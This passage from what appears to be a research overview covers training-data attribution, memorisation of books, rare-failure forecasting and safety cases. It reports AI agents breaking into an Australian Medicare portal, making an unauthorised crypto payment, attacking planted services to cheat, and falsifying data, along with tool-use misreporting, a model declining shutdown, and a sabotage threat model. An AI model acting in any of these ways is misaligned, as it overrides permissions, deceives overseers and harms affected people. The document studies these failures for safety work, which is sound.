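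A low leakage score can also come from a broken model. After NPO on WMDP, Reisizadeh and colleagues found no leakage in the model's free-form answers, but the answers were gibberish. When they added "Sorry, I don't know the answer" as a fifth option to the multiple-choice questions, the model chose it 94.2% of the time. A developer would have to test the model on ordinary biology questions before concluding that it had lost only the dangerous knowledge.

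### Whole books behind a low average

Averages over records can also hide how much of a particular work a model has memorised. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, studied Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several companies used for training. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, had memorised about 0.6% of the sequences they sampled from the collection. If all the books were equally long, this average could mean that the model had memorised 0.6% of every book, or about 1,200 books completely and nothing from the rest.

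To find out which books a model had memorised, the researchers moved through each book ten characters at a time. At each position they gave the model 50 tokens of the text and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as extractable if this probability was at least 0.1%, which requires an average probability of about 87% per token. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that lie in at least one extractable passage.

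In tests of 14 models on 200 books, half of them chosen at random, most models had memorised little of most books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised nearly all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter book. The table shows coverage at stricter thresholds. *Sandman Slim* is by one of the authors suing Meta.

| Model | Book | Probability at least 1% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Harry Potter | 90.89% | 43.26% |
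| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | Harry Potter | 25.48% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.10% |

Cooper and colleagues also checked how much of this could be guessing by running the procedure on books published after Llama's training ended. In the example they describe, the highest probability for any passage other than copyright notices and popular quotations was about 13 orders of magnitude below the threshold. Fifty exact tokens are far harder to guess than a short TOFU answer such as an author's genre, so passing the test is very strong evidence that the model memorised the passage.

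The test can still miss memorised text. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, coverage was about 12.5% when the model received 50 tokens and nearly 80% when it received 800. A company that reported the first figure as the share of the book in its model would considerably understate that share.

High coverage in short passages doesn't by itself show that anyone can extract the whole book. Cooper and colleagues tried to do so with Harry Potter. They gave Llama 3.1 70B only "Mr. and Mrs. D" and used a deterministic search for likely continuations, feeding the model its own output and inserting a heading whenever it stopped at the end of a chapter. The result was almost identical to the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. They describe this as an extreme case.

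The average of 0.6% is therefore misleading in a copyright dispute. It makes memorisation look negligible to J. K. Rowling's publisher, and may make it look universal to an author whose book the model hardly retains. Cooper and colleagues conclude that class actions are a poor fit for claims about memorisation, because each book and each model needs separate evidence.

The study also suggests what deleting a book would achieve. Microsoft did not train Phi 4 on whole copyrighted books, so the model resembles one retrained without them. When Cooper and colleagues tested it on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, they could extract only four small parts of the book, including quotations from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. Deleting the book would probably remove most of Coates's own prose from a model like Llama, but the famous quotations would remain because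 they appear all over the web.

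## Influence functions: tokens, documents, groups and training runs

Before deciding which training records to delete, a developer has to know which ones affected what a model learned. The direct test is to leave a record out, train again and compare the two models, but that takes a full training run per record. Influence functions estimate the result from the finished model, without retraining. They come from 1970s statistics, and researchers have applied them to neural networks since 2017.

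### From a record to an output

Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, set out the derivation in full. Suppose there are N training records, and ℓₖ(θ) is the loss on record k when the model's parameters are θ. Training finds the parameters with the lowest average loss. Now give record k a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises

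average loss + ε × ℓₖ(θ).

Removing a record from training is equivalent to changing its weight by ε = −1/N, because the extra term then cancels the record's share of the average.

At the minimum, the slope of this total is zero whatever the weight. Let gₖ be the gradient of the record's loss (its slope in each parameter) and H the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average loss curves. Differentiating the zero-slope condition with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

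H × dθ/dε + gₖ = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹gₖ.

A record moves the parameters furthest if its gradient is large and lies in a direction where the loss curves little. Multiplying by −1/N gives the estimated shift from removing the record, H⁻¹gₖ/N. If f is the output of interest, such as the probability of a certain answer, and ∇f is its gradient, then

change in f ≈ ∇f · H⁻¹gₖ / N.

This involves two straight-line approximations. One assumes that the parameters keep moving at their initial rate from ε = 0 to ε = −1/N, and the other assumes that the output changes in proportion to the change in the parameters. For a model that stores the average of N numbers, the formula gives (N − 1)/N of the true change when one number is removed. The error is negligible for one number in a million, but if half the numbers are removed, the estimate is half the true change.

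The derivation also assumes that training has reached a minimum where H is invertible, which is unrealistic for a large neural network. H is also too big to compute, since it would have 10¹⁸ entries for a model with a billion parameters. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters by approximating H with EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately. They warn that influence functions match actual retraining poorly in neural networks. In their view, the formula instead approximates how the trained model would shift if the record's weight changed but the model had to stay close to its current parameters and outputs.

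### Two documents that teach one fact

Suppose two documents in the training data state the same fact, and a single parameter θ determines how the model answers a yes-or-no question about it. The model is right with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). Training minimises the sum of −ln p over the documents that state the fact, plus a small penalty, 0.005θ², that keeps θ from growing without limit. If neither document is in the data, θ is 0 and the model is right with probability 1/2.

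| Documents left | Correct after retraining | Influence function's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 98.0% | – |
| One | 96.6% | 97.3% |
| Neither | 50.0% | 96.5% |

Removing either document alone lowers the model's accuracy by 1.4 percentage points, but removing both lowers it by 48. The influence function estimates about 0.8 points for each document, or 1.6 for the pair. It uses slopes calculated with both documents present, when the model is already almost certain, so it greatly underestimates the effect of removing both.

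If two documents teach a model the same fact, an auditor who checks them one at a time would find that neither has much influence, even with perfect retraining. A reader of the auditor's report might wrongly conclude that the model learned the fact somewhere else. The same mistake is possible for any behaviour that several records teach. Retraining without each pair of documents would reveal the two documents' joint influence, but 1,000 documents form 499,500 pairs, and the auditor would still miss a fact taught by three documents.

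### Adding up the influence of a group

The standard estimate for a group of records is the sum of their individual influences. If every record in the group gets the same extra weight, the sum of their gradients replaces gₖ in the derivation, and the remaining steps only multiply that sum by fixed quantities. When the model is retrained, the group's effect need not equal the sum of the individual records' effects.

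In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) tested how well influence functions predict the effect of removing groups of training records. They trained logistic regression models, which are much simpler than neural networks, on five datasets. For each dataset they built 1,700 groups containing between 0.25% and 25% of the records, mostly choosing similar records to make the approximation as inaccurate as possible. The predicted and actual effects had rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99, but the errors were often large, and the predictions were usually too small. A developer could therefore have used the predictions to find the most important groups, but not to measure the size of their effects.

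Koh and colleagues also showed that theory doesn't guarantee this. They constructed artificial data on which the influence of some groups had the opposite sign to a more accurate estimate of their effect. For m identical copies of a record, they derived a correction:

better estimate = influence / (1 − mc),

where c is the share of the curvature in the record's direction that comes from one copy. In the example of the two documents, m is 2 and c is about 0.397. The influence function predicts that removing both will lower θ by 0.81. Dividing this by 0.207 gives 3.91, which is the true change. If many other records taught the same fact, c would be small and the simple sum would be nearly right. Koh and colleagues could not explain why the correlations on real data were so high, and they left open whether the result would hold for neural networks.

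The newer results from Heo and colleagues suggest that it often doesn't. Their method adds a term for every pair of records in the group:

change in f ≈ (1/N) Σ ∇f · uᵢ + (1/2N²) Σ uᵢᵀ H_f uⱼ.

Here uᵢ is H⁻¹gᵢ, H_f is the matrix of second derivatives of the output, and the second sum runs over all pairs of records, including each record paired with itself. If f is a loss that curves upwards, a pair's term is positive when the two records shift the model in similar directions and negative when they shift it in opposite directions.

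They tested the method on six dataset-model pairs, with models ranging from logistic regression to a small image network. Each group contained 400 records (100 for the smallest dataset) on which the model gave similar outputs. The plain sum predicted the ranking of groups well in some cases and hardly at all in others. Adding the pairwise term improved the rank correlation in all six, by up to 0.67.

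Duplicates also cause problems when developers add data. Heo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, on about 5% of a pool of 270,000 examples, chosen separately for each of seven tasks. Choosing examples by the plain sum gave an average score of 57.31, worse than the 63.00 from a random choice, because the highest-scoring examples tend to resemble one another. Adding the pairwise term raised the average to 66.85, and the method was the best of those tested on five of the seven tasks. On school arithmetic problems, choosing examples whose text representations resembled the task worked better.

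For the two documents above, however, the pairwise term would increase the predicted loss of accuracy only from 1.6 to 2.2 points. Most of the error here is in the estimated shift in the parameters, and the term corrects only the estimate of how the output responds to that shift. Heo and colleagues tried combining their term with an earlier correction for the parameter shift, but the combination either made almost no difference or made the predictions substantially worse.

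### Token scores within a document

A document's loss is a sum or average over its tokens, so its gradient is too. Its influence therefore divides into a score for each token:

influence of document = Σ ∇f · H⁻¹gₜ / N,

where gₜ is the part of the gradient that comes from position t. Grosse and colleagues introduced this token-level view for large language models. It can show, for example, that one sentence accounts for most of a long document's influence.

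A token's score doesn't measure the effect of deleting that token, because the gradient at each position depends on the rest of the text. For example, a model may gather information about a whole sentence at its full stop, which could then get a high score. The scores also appear one position early. If a document is influential because the model learns to predict "George" after "President", the highlighted word is "President". Grosse and colleagues found the scores useful for locating the relevant part of a document but learned little from whether individual scores were positive or negative.

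In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how token scores affect the search for a fact's sources. They fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter language model on invented facts, such as new functions that always return the same value, so they knew exactly which documents taught each fact. If N documents taught a fact, they measured recall as the share of those documents among the N highest-scoring ones.

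Recall on the invented functions fell as the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50. It dropped from about 0.9 to below 0.1 for TRAK, an attribution method that compresses gradients, and from 0.70 to 0.45 for EK-FAC. Adding irrelevant documents written in the same format as the test questions reduced TRAK's recall to almost zero and also hurt EK-FAC. Keyword search did well throughout because the invented functions had distinctive names.

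Yu and colleagues found that only a few tokens in each document carried the relevant evidence and that averaging over the whole document diluted it. Suppose, for illustration, that ten of a document's 1,000 tokens each score 5, and all other tokens have random scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The ten tokens add 50 to the document's total, but among 1,500 irrelevant documents of the same length, the highest total would be around 100 by chance. Averaging only the ten highest token scores in each document gives at least 5 for the relevant document and about 2.7 for a typical irrelevant one.

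The usual training loss makes this worse because its gradient contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives the correct token. If the model predicts a token with 99% confidence, that token's gradient is multiplied by 0.01, even if the token states the fact. Yu and colleagues removed this factor by using the negative log-odds, −ln(p/(1 − p)), as the loss.

In one test with 50 documents per fact and distracting text, a simple gradient method had a recall of 0.01. Using only the top ten tokens raised it to 0.30, changing the loss raised it to 0.35, and doing both raised it to 1.00. Across six methods and all test settings, making both changes improved average recall by 35 to 72 percentage points.

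Changing the loss seems more widely useful than using only the top ten tokens. On an existing benchmark of real facts, the researchers deleted the highest-scoring documents, retrained the model and measured how much its accuracy fell. The new loss increased the fall for TRAK from 8% to 40%. With the new loss in place, using only the top ten tokens changed the other methods' results by at most six percentage points in either direction. All the tests used single-token answers, so they don't measure how well the method would trace a long response.

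Finding the documents that state a fact is also a different task from estimating the effect of removing one of them. When 50 documents state the same fact, removing one changes almost nothing, so a near-zero score can correctly estimate that document's effect but be useless for finding it. A score based on ten tokens and a different loss is better for finding documents, but it no longer estimates the effect of removing one.

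### Differences between training runs

Chance in training also affects any comparison between a model and one retrained without a particular training record, since even two runs on the same data produce somewhat different models.

Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, measured this variation in small image classifiers, using 150 images of handwritten digits and 500 small photographs. They trained models with and without each training image, from ten random starting points, and saved five versions near the end of each run. For each test image, they then tested whether the effect of removing a training image was distinguishable from the variation between models.

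For most pairs of a training image and a test image, the training image had no clear effect on the model's output for the test image. The average p-value was 0.331 for digits and 0.692 for photographs. If no training image had any effect, valid p-values would average 0.5. The test may therefore have been too cautious on photographs, but it found no evidence there that a typical training image mattered. When all runs began from the same starting point and only the order of the data varied, the averages fell to 0.025 for digits and 0.487 for photographs. In most experiments, a few pairs showed a stable effect, and Nguyen and colleagues recommend relying on influence estimates only for such pairs.

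More training runs can reveal a smaller effect, but the number needed grows quickly as the effect shrinks. If removing a record changes an output by a tenth of the standard deviation between runs, a developer needs about 1,570 runs with the record and 1,570 without it for an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level.

In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) propose defining a record's influence as the difference between the distribution of outputs across training runs with the record and the distribution without it. They suggest several ways to measure this difference, including the change in the mean, the change in the variance and the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution would have to move to match the other.

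The choice of measure can change which record looks most important. In a small regression example, removing one data point changed the average prediction most, while removing another changed the average only modestly but made predictions vary much more from run to run. This could matter for safety. Suppose every model trained with a certain record gives a harmful answer 10% of the time, but without the record, one model in ten always gives it and the rest never do. The average rate is still 10%, so the record has no influence on the mean, but removing it creates a one-in-ten chance of releasing a model that always gives the harmful answer.

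Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that noise explains much of the mismatch between influence estimates and retraining results. Removing one record from a large dataset barely changes the distribution of trained models, so comparing two individual models is a poor way to check an estimate. They also prove that the influence formula can hold without a single best set of parameters, if training settles into one of many local minima and meets several other conditions. Nguyen and colleagues offer some evidence that noise isn't the whole explanation, since even the average scores of the methods they tested didn't correlate with the average effects of retraining. But those averages were also noisy, so the cause of the mismatch remains unclear.

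When a system collects new training data as it learns, removing a record can also change which records it collects later. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) therefore treats this change as part of the record's effect. An estimate that holds the rest of the data fixed would leave the change out.

### Choosing the unit

To debug one output, a developer needs to examine the particular model that produced it. Document and token scores suit this purpose because they take little enough computation to calculate for many records and can point to text that a person can read. Grosse and colleagues looked for the sources of an answer in which an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top result was a science fiction scene in which a computer, Hal, asks its crew for reasons to leave. For an 810-million-parameter model, the top results mostly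 just shared phrases with the answer, such as "continue existing". These are good leads, but the researchers may have missed more important sources because they searched only part of the training data and analysed models from before the assistant's fine-tuning.

The number of documents worth reading depends on the behaviour. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, trained one small model on Wikipedia and another on literary texts. They measured how much one further training step on the most influential passages changed the probability of a generated text. Using the top 20 passages instead of only the top one reduced the change from 134% to 77% for the Wikipedia model but increased it from 98% to 471% for the literary model. The increase suggests that many passages together shape a writing style.

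Crediting a source requires scoring everything it contributed. Koh and colleagues did this for people who wrote sentences for a language dataset. The most prolific writer contributed 35,000 examples, but the number of examples a person contributed did not predict their influence on the model's performance. Paying per example would therefore have poorly reflected each person's effect on the model.

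Even with the right group, we still need a rule for dividing credit between sources that overlap. If two publishers each own one of the two documents above, crediting each publisher with the effect of removing its document alone would give each 1.4 points, although the documents together contributed 48. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, averages each document's contribution over every order in which the documents could be added. The first document added contributes 46.6 points and the second contributes 1.4, so each publisher gets 24.

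The choice of attribution method can also matter. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven models. Methods based on different information, such as gradients or word overlap, ranked the training documents very differently. A publisher with a low score under one method could therefore reasonably ask to be scored with another.

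Showing that a dataset doesn't teach a certain behaviour takes evidence about the whole dataset over several training runs. Low influence scores for individual records aren't enough, because records can duplicate one another and scores vary by chance. *f-INE* (2025) found that merely shuffling the data changed the scores from three common methods considerably, and warns that deleting records with low scores in one run may unexpectedly hurt performance in the next.

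Retraining without the dataset isn't enough either, because if the behaviour remains, another dataset may also teach it, just as either of the two documents was enough to teach the fact. The developer also needs to add the dataset to training data that doesn't produce the behaviour and see whether the behaviour appears. If it appears in none of five such runs, it could still appear in up to 45% of runs, by the exact bound for tests without failures.

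## Deployments: rare failures at full scale

Developers test language models on hundreds or thousands of queries, but the released models answer billions. If a model answers 1,000 independent test queries without a failure, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 0.3% on its failure rate, which would allow three million failures in a billion queries. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that, because of this difference in scale, events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent in deployment.

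Nobody can run a billion test queries before every release, so Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to get more information from each query. They measured its elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled response to it shows a given behaviour. If a model refuses a dangerous request 499 times out of 500, a test that samples one response will almost always record a pass, but the elicitation probability of 0.2% shows that the request sometimes works.

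### Three measures of deployment risk

For a deployment that receives n queries with elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, Jones and colleagues define three quantities:

- The worst-query risk is the highest of the n probabilities.
- The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose probability is above a chosen threshold, such as 50%.
- The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure if the model answers each query once, which is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

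Two invented deployments of 10,000 queries show how these can differ:

| Deployment | Worst-query risk | Queries above 50% | Aggregate risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every query fails 0.01% of the time | 0.01% | None | 63% |
| One query fails 63% of the time and the rest never do | 63% | 0.01% | 63% |

Blocking a single query would make the second deployment safe but would barely reduce the risk in the first. Jones and colleagues also saw many small probabilities add up to a high aggregate risk in their experiments.

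### Extrapolating from the ten highest scores

To forecast the worst-query risk for 100,000 queries, a developer needs to know the probability that only one query in 100,000 reaches. A test of 1,000 queries probably doesn't include such a query, so the method extends the trend among the worst queries it does include:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each of m test queries.
2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
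3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, find the share s of test queries that score at least as high, from 1/m for the highest to 10/m for the tenth.
4. Fit a straight line, ln s = aψ + b, to the ten points.
5. Extend the line to s = 1/n, where n is the number of queries in the deployment. This gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a.
6. Convert the score back to a probability, p = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the highest probability is 1%, the tenth highest is 0.01%, and all ten scores lie on a line. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries then replaces the highest probability with its square root:

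| Queries | Forecast of the highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 32% |
| 1,000,000 | 56% |

If the other queries follow the same line, sampling one response to each of the 1,000 test queries would reveal no failures about 98% of the time. But in a deployment of 100,000 queries, the chance of at least one failure would be over 99%.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many random values follows one of three families of distributions, and for one of them, the Gumbel, ln s falls in a straight line at high scores. Jones and colleagues expected a Gumbel distribution by analogy with the way a model's loss falls as training increases. The analogy isn't a proof, so the method has to be judged by how well its forecasts work.

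### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiment used 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. For each question, a language model wrote 100,000 queries meant to elicit the answer, and the researchers divided these into small test sets and large simulated deployments. They compared their method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores in the test. The table gives each method's average error as a factor, so 10 means a forecast was typically ten times too high or too low.

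| Quantity | Test queries | Deployment queries | Error using the ten highest scores | Error using all scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 100–1,000 | 10,000–90,000 | 47 | 235 |
| Behaviour frequency | 100–1,000 | Up to 100,000 | 6 | 4,500 |
| Aggregate risk | 1,000 | 10,000–500,000 | 19 | 330 |

Forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Some of the rest must have been wrong by factors of thousands, because the average error was as high as 47. Many of these misses probably matter little, because the researchers mostly measured the probability of one exact sentence, which was usually tiny. A forecast of one in a billion when the truth is one in a million is wrong by a factor of 1,000, but both probabilities are very small.

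More encouragingly, the method underestimated worst-query risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method. Underestimates give developers false confidence. Increasing the test from 100 to 1,000 queries also reduced the method's typical error from a factor of about 105 to about 22, while the simpler method barely improved.

In a more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword that a useful answer would contain. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%. But this took at least 100 responses per query, so testing 1,000 queries would take at least 100,000. A developer could reduce that number by stopping early on queries that are clearly not among the ten worst.

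All these experiments drew the test and deployment queries from the same source, but real attackers change their queries after seeing the model's answers, and users find new uses for a more capable model. The forecasts also depend on only ten scores, so another random test set could give a noticeably different line. The simulated deployments were at most about a thousand times larger than the tests, so a forecast for billions of queries relies on the line continuing well beyond the range anyone has checked.

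Several papers build on this work. The method in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) gives precise probabilities for individual rare events, which could be used in the forecast. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead trains the agent so that a small test gives a better forecast of its worst case in deployment.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports reliable forecasts of the worst query on unseen data. The data were 309 harmful requests with 25 paraphrases each, randomly split into 30% for the test and 70% for the simulated deployment. With that many paraphrases, nearly every request would appear in both parts, so the result provides little evidence about new kinds of requests.

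### Replaying real conversations

Developers can also make test queries realistic by reusing real ones. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI with de-identified ChatGPT conversations. They cut each conversation off after a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next response. Another model then checked the response for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The team used the share of bad responses as a forecast and compared it with the share in real traffic after the release.

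When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the replays predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. OpenAI's usual test, which uses deliberately difficult prompts, was right 54% of the time on the same categories. However, the replays for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's.

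The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Even at such low rates, a billion responses would include 17,000 and 352,000 cases respectively. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the replay software and the live product, and expect to be able to fix them.

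Replays also make it harder for a model to recognise that it is in a test. When the researchers asked a model to tell tests from real use, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of transcripts from traditional evaluations, compared with 5.38% of real conversations and a similar share of replays.

Replay is still likely to miss very rare failures. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the risky conversations and correcting for the imbalance afterwards. If 1% of conversations are risky and contain practically all the failures, replaying only those would reveal 100 times as many failures per conversation, and the developer would divide the measured rate by 100 to estimate the rate across all conversations. This works only if the developer knows which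 conversations are risky. The tool in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) is meant to find the kinds of prompt where severe behaviour is concentrated.

Small simulations still help find common faults. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the bank Nubank tests customer-service agents in batches of 100 simulated conversations, each batch taking under ten minutes. These tests caught failed tool calls and a faulty server configuration. A batch with no failures would only put an upper bound of about 3% on the failure rate, so the bank also evaluates the agents in live use.

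### What an absence of failures shows

OpenAI used replays again for GPT-6 Astra, with 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. Its monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses (0.063%) for actions a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without approval. It flagged 73 (0.135%) for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model received a flag at the highest severity level, which covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. If the tasks are independent, the upper bound on the rate of such flags is about one in 18,000 tasks.

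On 9 September 2026, six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a clarification that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". Other results in the card illustrate this. In one test, OpenAI gave the models very hard hacking challenges and planted two other services that they could break into to cheat. Sol mounted a substantial attack on these services in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never attacked them. But the UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra took malicious actions outside its assigned task in 60 of 499 simulated hacking challenges when the instructions didn't mention internet access. When the instructions ruled it out more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500. Astra often considered that these challenges might be simulated, so it might behave differently against real targets.

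A small test can also miss rare failures entirely. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave both models a simulated research task. Sol falsified data in 36 of 100 runs, and Astra did so in 17 of 10,000. If Apollo had run Astra only 100 times, it would have had an 84% chance of finding no falsified data.

### One model with many users

A popular model runs as thousands of copies that share the same weights, so a given query has the same elicitation probability on every copy, though the responses may differ. If somebody posts online a query that elicits a failure 30% of the time, and 1,000 people each try it once, about 300 will get the failure. A forecast based on ordinary queries doesn't account for this, because the post changes which queries people send.

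Shared flaws make the number of failures much less predictable, even if the average stays the same. Suppose a model has a million users. If each user independently has a 0.1% chance of suffering a failure, the total will almost certainly be between 900 and 1,100. If instead the model has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that affects a tenth of its users, the average is also 1,000, but the actual total is either zero or about 100,000. A company with enough staff to correct 1,000 failures couldn't cope with 100,000.

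Copies also share system prompts and tools, which developers change after release, so a test before release can't cover everything users will receive. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates typically varied more within one model's lifetime than between successive models, possibly because of such changes. But a fix also reaches everyone at once, as when OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update to GPT-4o.

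### People failed by every system

A person who gets poor results from one product can switch to another, unless the other products fail them too. In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) call it systemic failure when every available system fails the same person. They imagine three companies that each wrongly reject two of ten excellent job candidates, an error rate of 20% regardless of which two they reject. If all three reject the same two people, those two are left without a job. If each company rejects different people, everyone has at least two companies willing to hire them.

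Toups and colleagues measured how often this happens using the results of an earlier audit of commercial systems for recognising speech, facial emotions and the sentiment of a text. The audit ran three systems on each of 11 datasets, four of which are shown in the table. The third column is the product of the three systems' error rates, which is the share of items all three would get wrong if their errors were independent.

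| Dataset | Error rate of the best system | All three wrong, if independent | All three wrong, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIGIT (speech) | 21.7% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| RAFDB (facial emotion) | 28.3% | 3.8% | 15.2% |
| SHOP (sentiment) | 7.8% | 0.09% | 3.9% |
| WAIMAI (sentiment) | 11.0% | 0.30% | 6.5% |

In all 11 datasets, the three systems failed together more often than they would have if their errors were independent. About half of the best system's errors on SHOP, and 59% on WAIMAI, were shared by all three, so switching to another system would have avoided about half of those errors at most.

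Improving one system usually did little for the people every system failed. Amazon's sentiment system corrected 303 errors on WAIMAI between 2020 and 2021, but none were on texts that both competitors also got wrong. Across all the improvements Toups and colleagues examined, errors that every competitor also made were 27% of those a system could have corrected but only 10% of those it did correct.

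Some of the overlap may arise because certain items are hard for any system. Toups and colleagues chose not to adjust for difficulty, since what is hard for a machine may be easy for a person, and they had no trouble labelling the examples they looked at themselves. The audit also counted dataset items rather than people who had tried all three products, and the systems are much older than today's language models. But if three employers screened candidates with the same model and instructions, their errors would probably overlap more than those of three separately built systems.

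### Rates and counts

*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that by mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its AI agents misbehaving. Most took place in May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them only months later. In one, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and used the wallet to make an unauthorised payment.

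An agent's breach of an Australian government website is especially well documented because parliament received almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent's task on 19 June was to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It emailed the agency responsible for the portal on 10 September, 83 days after the breach.

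If there were two billion runs, 19 cases would be about one in 100 million. This isn't a sound estimate of the failure rate, because the 19 cases may not all come from the runs OpenAI reviewed, and the review may have missed others. The catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* may also miss incidents, because it relies mostly on public reports. Its compilers can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies didn't catch or report.

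Even an accurate rate would have been of limited use to the Australian government. Suppose OpenAI had announced in May that its agents broke into outside systems in one run in 100 million. Anyone who knew there would be two billion runs could have expected about 20 break-ins, which is a good reason to set up monitoring and a system for warning victims quickly. But the government couldn't have worked out how likely its own portal was to be broken into. That depends on how often agents visit the portal and how well it is protected, whereas a rate per run averages over every website the agents use.

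After the breach, people needed to know what the agent had taken. OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patient-level records or personal information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI took "way too long" to reveal the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). The rate per run is irrelevant both to what the agent took and to how long OpenAI took to reveal the breach.

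Incident counts are a poor way to compare models, though. In OpenAI's replays, Astra received 53% fewer serious flags than Sol on the same tasks. If people gave Astra three times as many tasks, it would produce about 40% more incidents than Sol despite being safer per task. Better monitoring also raises the count. OpenAI has extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning runs and model evaluations, so it may now find incidents it would previously have missed.

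A developer can also reduce the number of incidents without making the model better behaved. Forlini reports that OpenAI now blocks models from the live internet during training and evaluation. The block keeps agents in those runs from reaching government websites, but they may be just as likely as before to break into one if given access.

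## Safety cases: from an error rate to a claim about harm

The main claim of a safety case is that using a certain system in a certain setting, for some period, won't cause unacceptable harm, because that is what a regulator or a company's board has to decide. Most of the evidence comes from responses or tasks, because testers can score those. The safety case has to supply the steps from that evidence to the claim about harm. For example, a government can't tell from an AI agent's failure rate per run how likely the agent is to break into a government website.

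Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, date the first formal safety cases to 1965, in the UK nuclear industry. The writer of a safety case divides the main claim into smaller claims until there is evidence for each one. A good safety case also lists defeaters, which are possible facts that would undermine the evidence. For the hospital chatbot, the chain might look like this:

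| Claim | What it is about | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Graders found no wrong doses in 3,000 test conversations | The test | Graders recognise wrong doses |
| At most 0.1% of such conversations contain a wrong dose, with 95% confidence | Conversations like those in the test | The conversations are independent |
| The same limit holds for the nurses' conversations | Real conversations | The test resembles the hospital's use, now and later |
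| At most 200 conversations a year contain a wrong dose, on average | The deployment | The nurses have 200,000 conversations a year |
| At most two of those a year lead to a patient getting a wrong dose, on average | Harm to patients | Pharmacists catch 99% of the errors |

Testing the chatbot supports only the first two claims. If its mistakes look so plausible that pharmacists catch only 90% of them, the last figure rises from 2 to 20, even though the model and its error rate have not changed.

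### A safety case based on debate

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, wrote such an argument at the UK AI Security Institute for a hypothetical agent that does research inside an AI company. They want to rule out sabotage, such as faking experimental data or putting false claims into a paper on AI safety. The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, let it run for perhaps 12 hours, receive something like a research paper, and then reset the datacentre.

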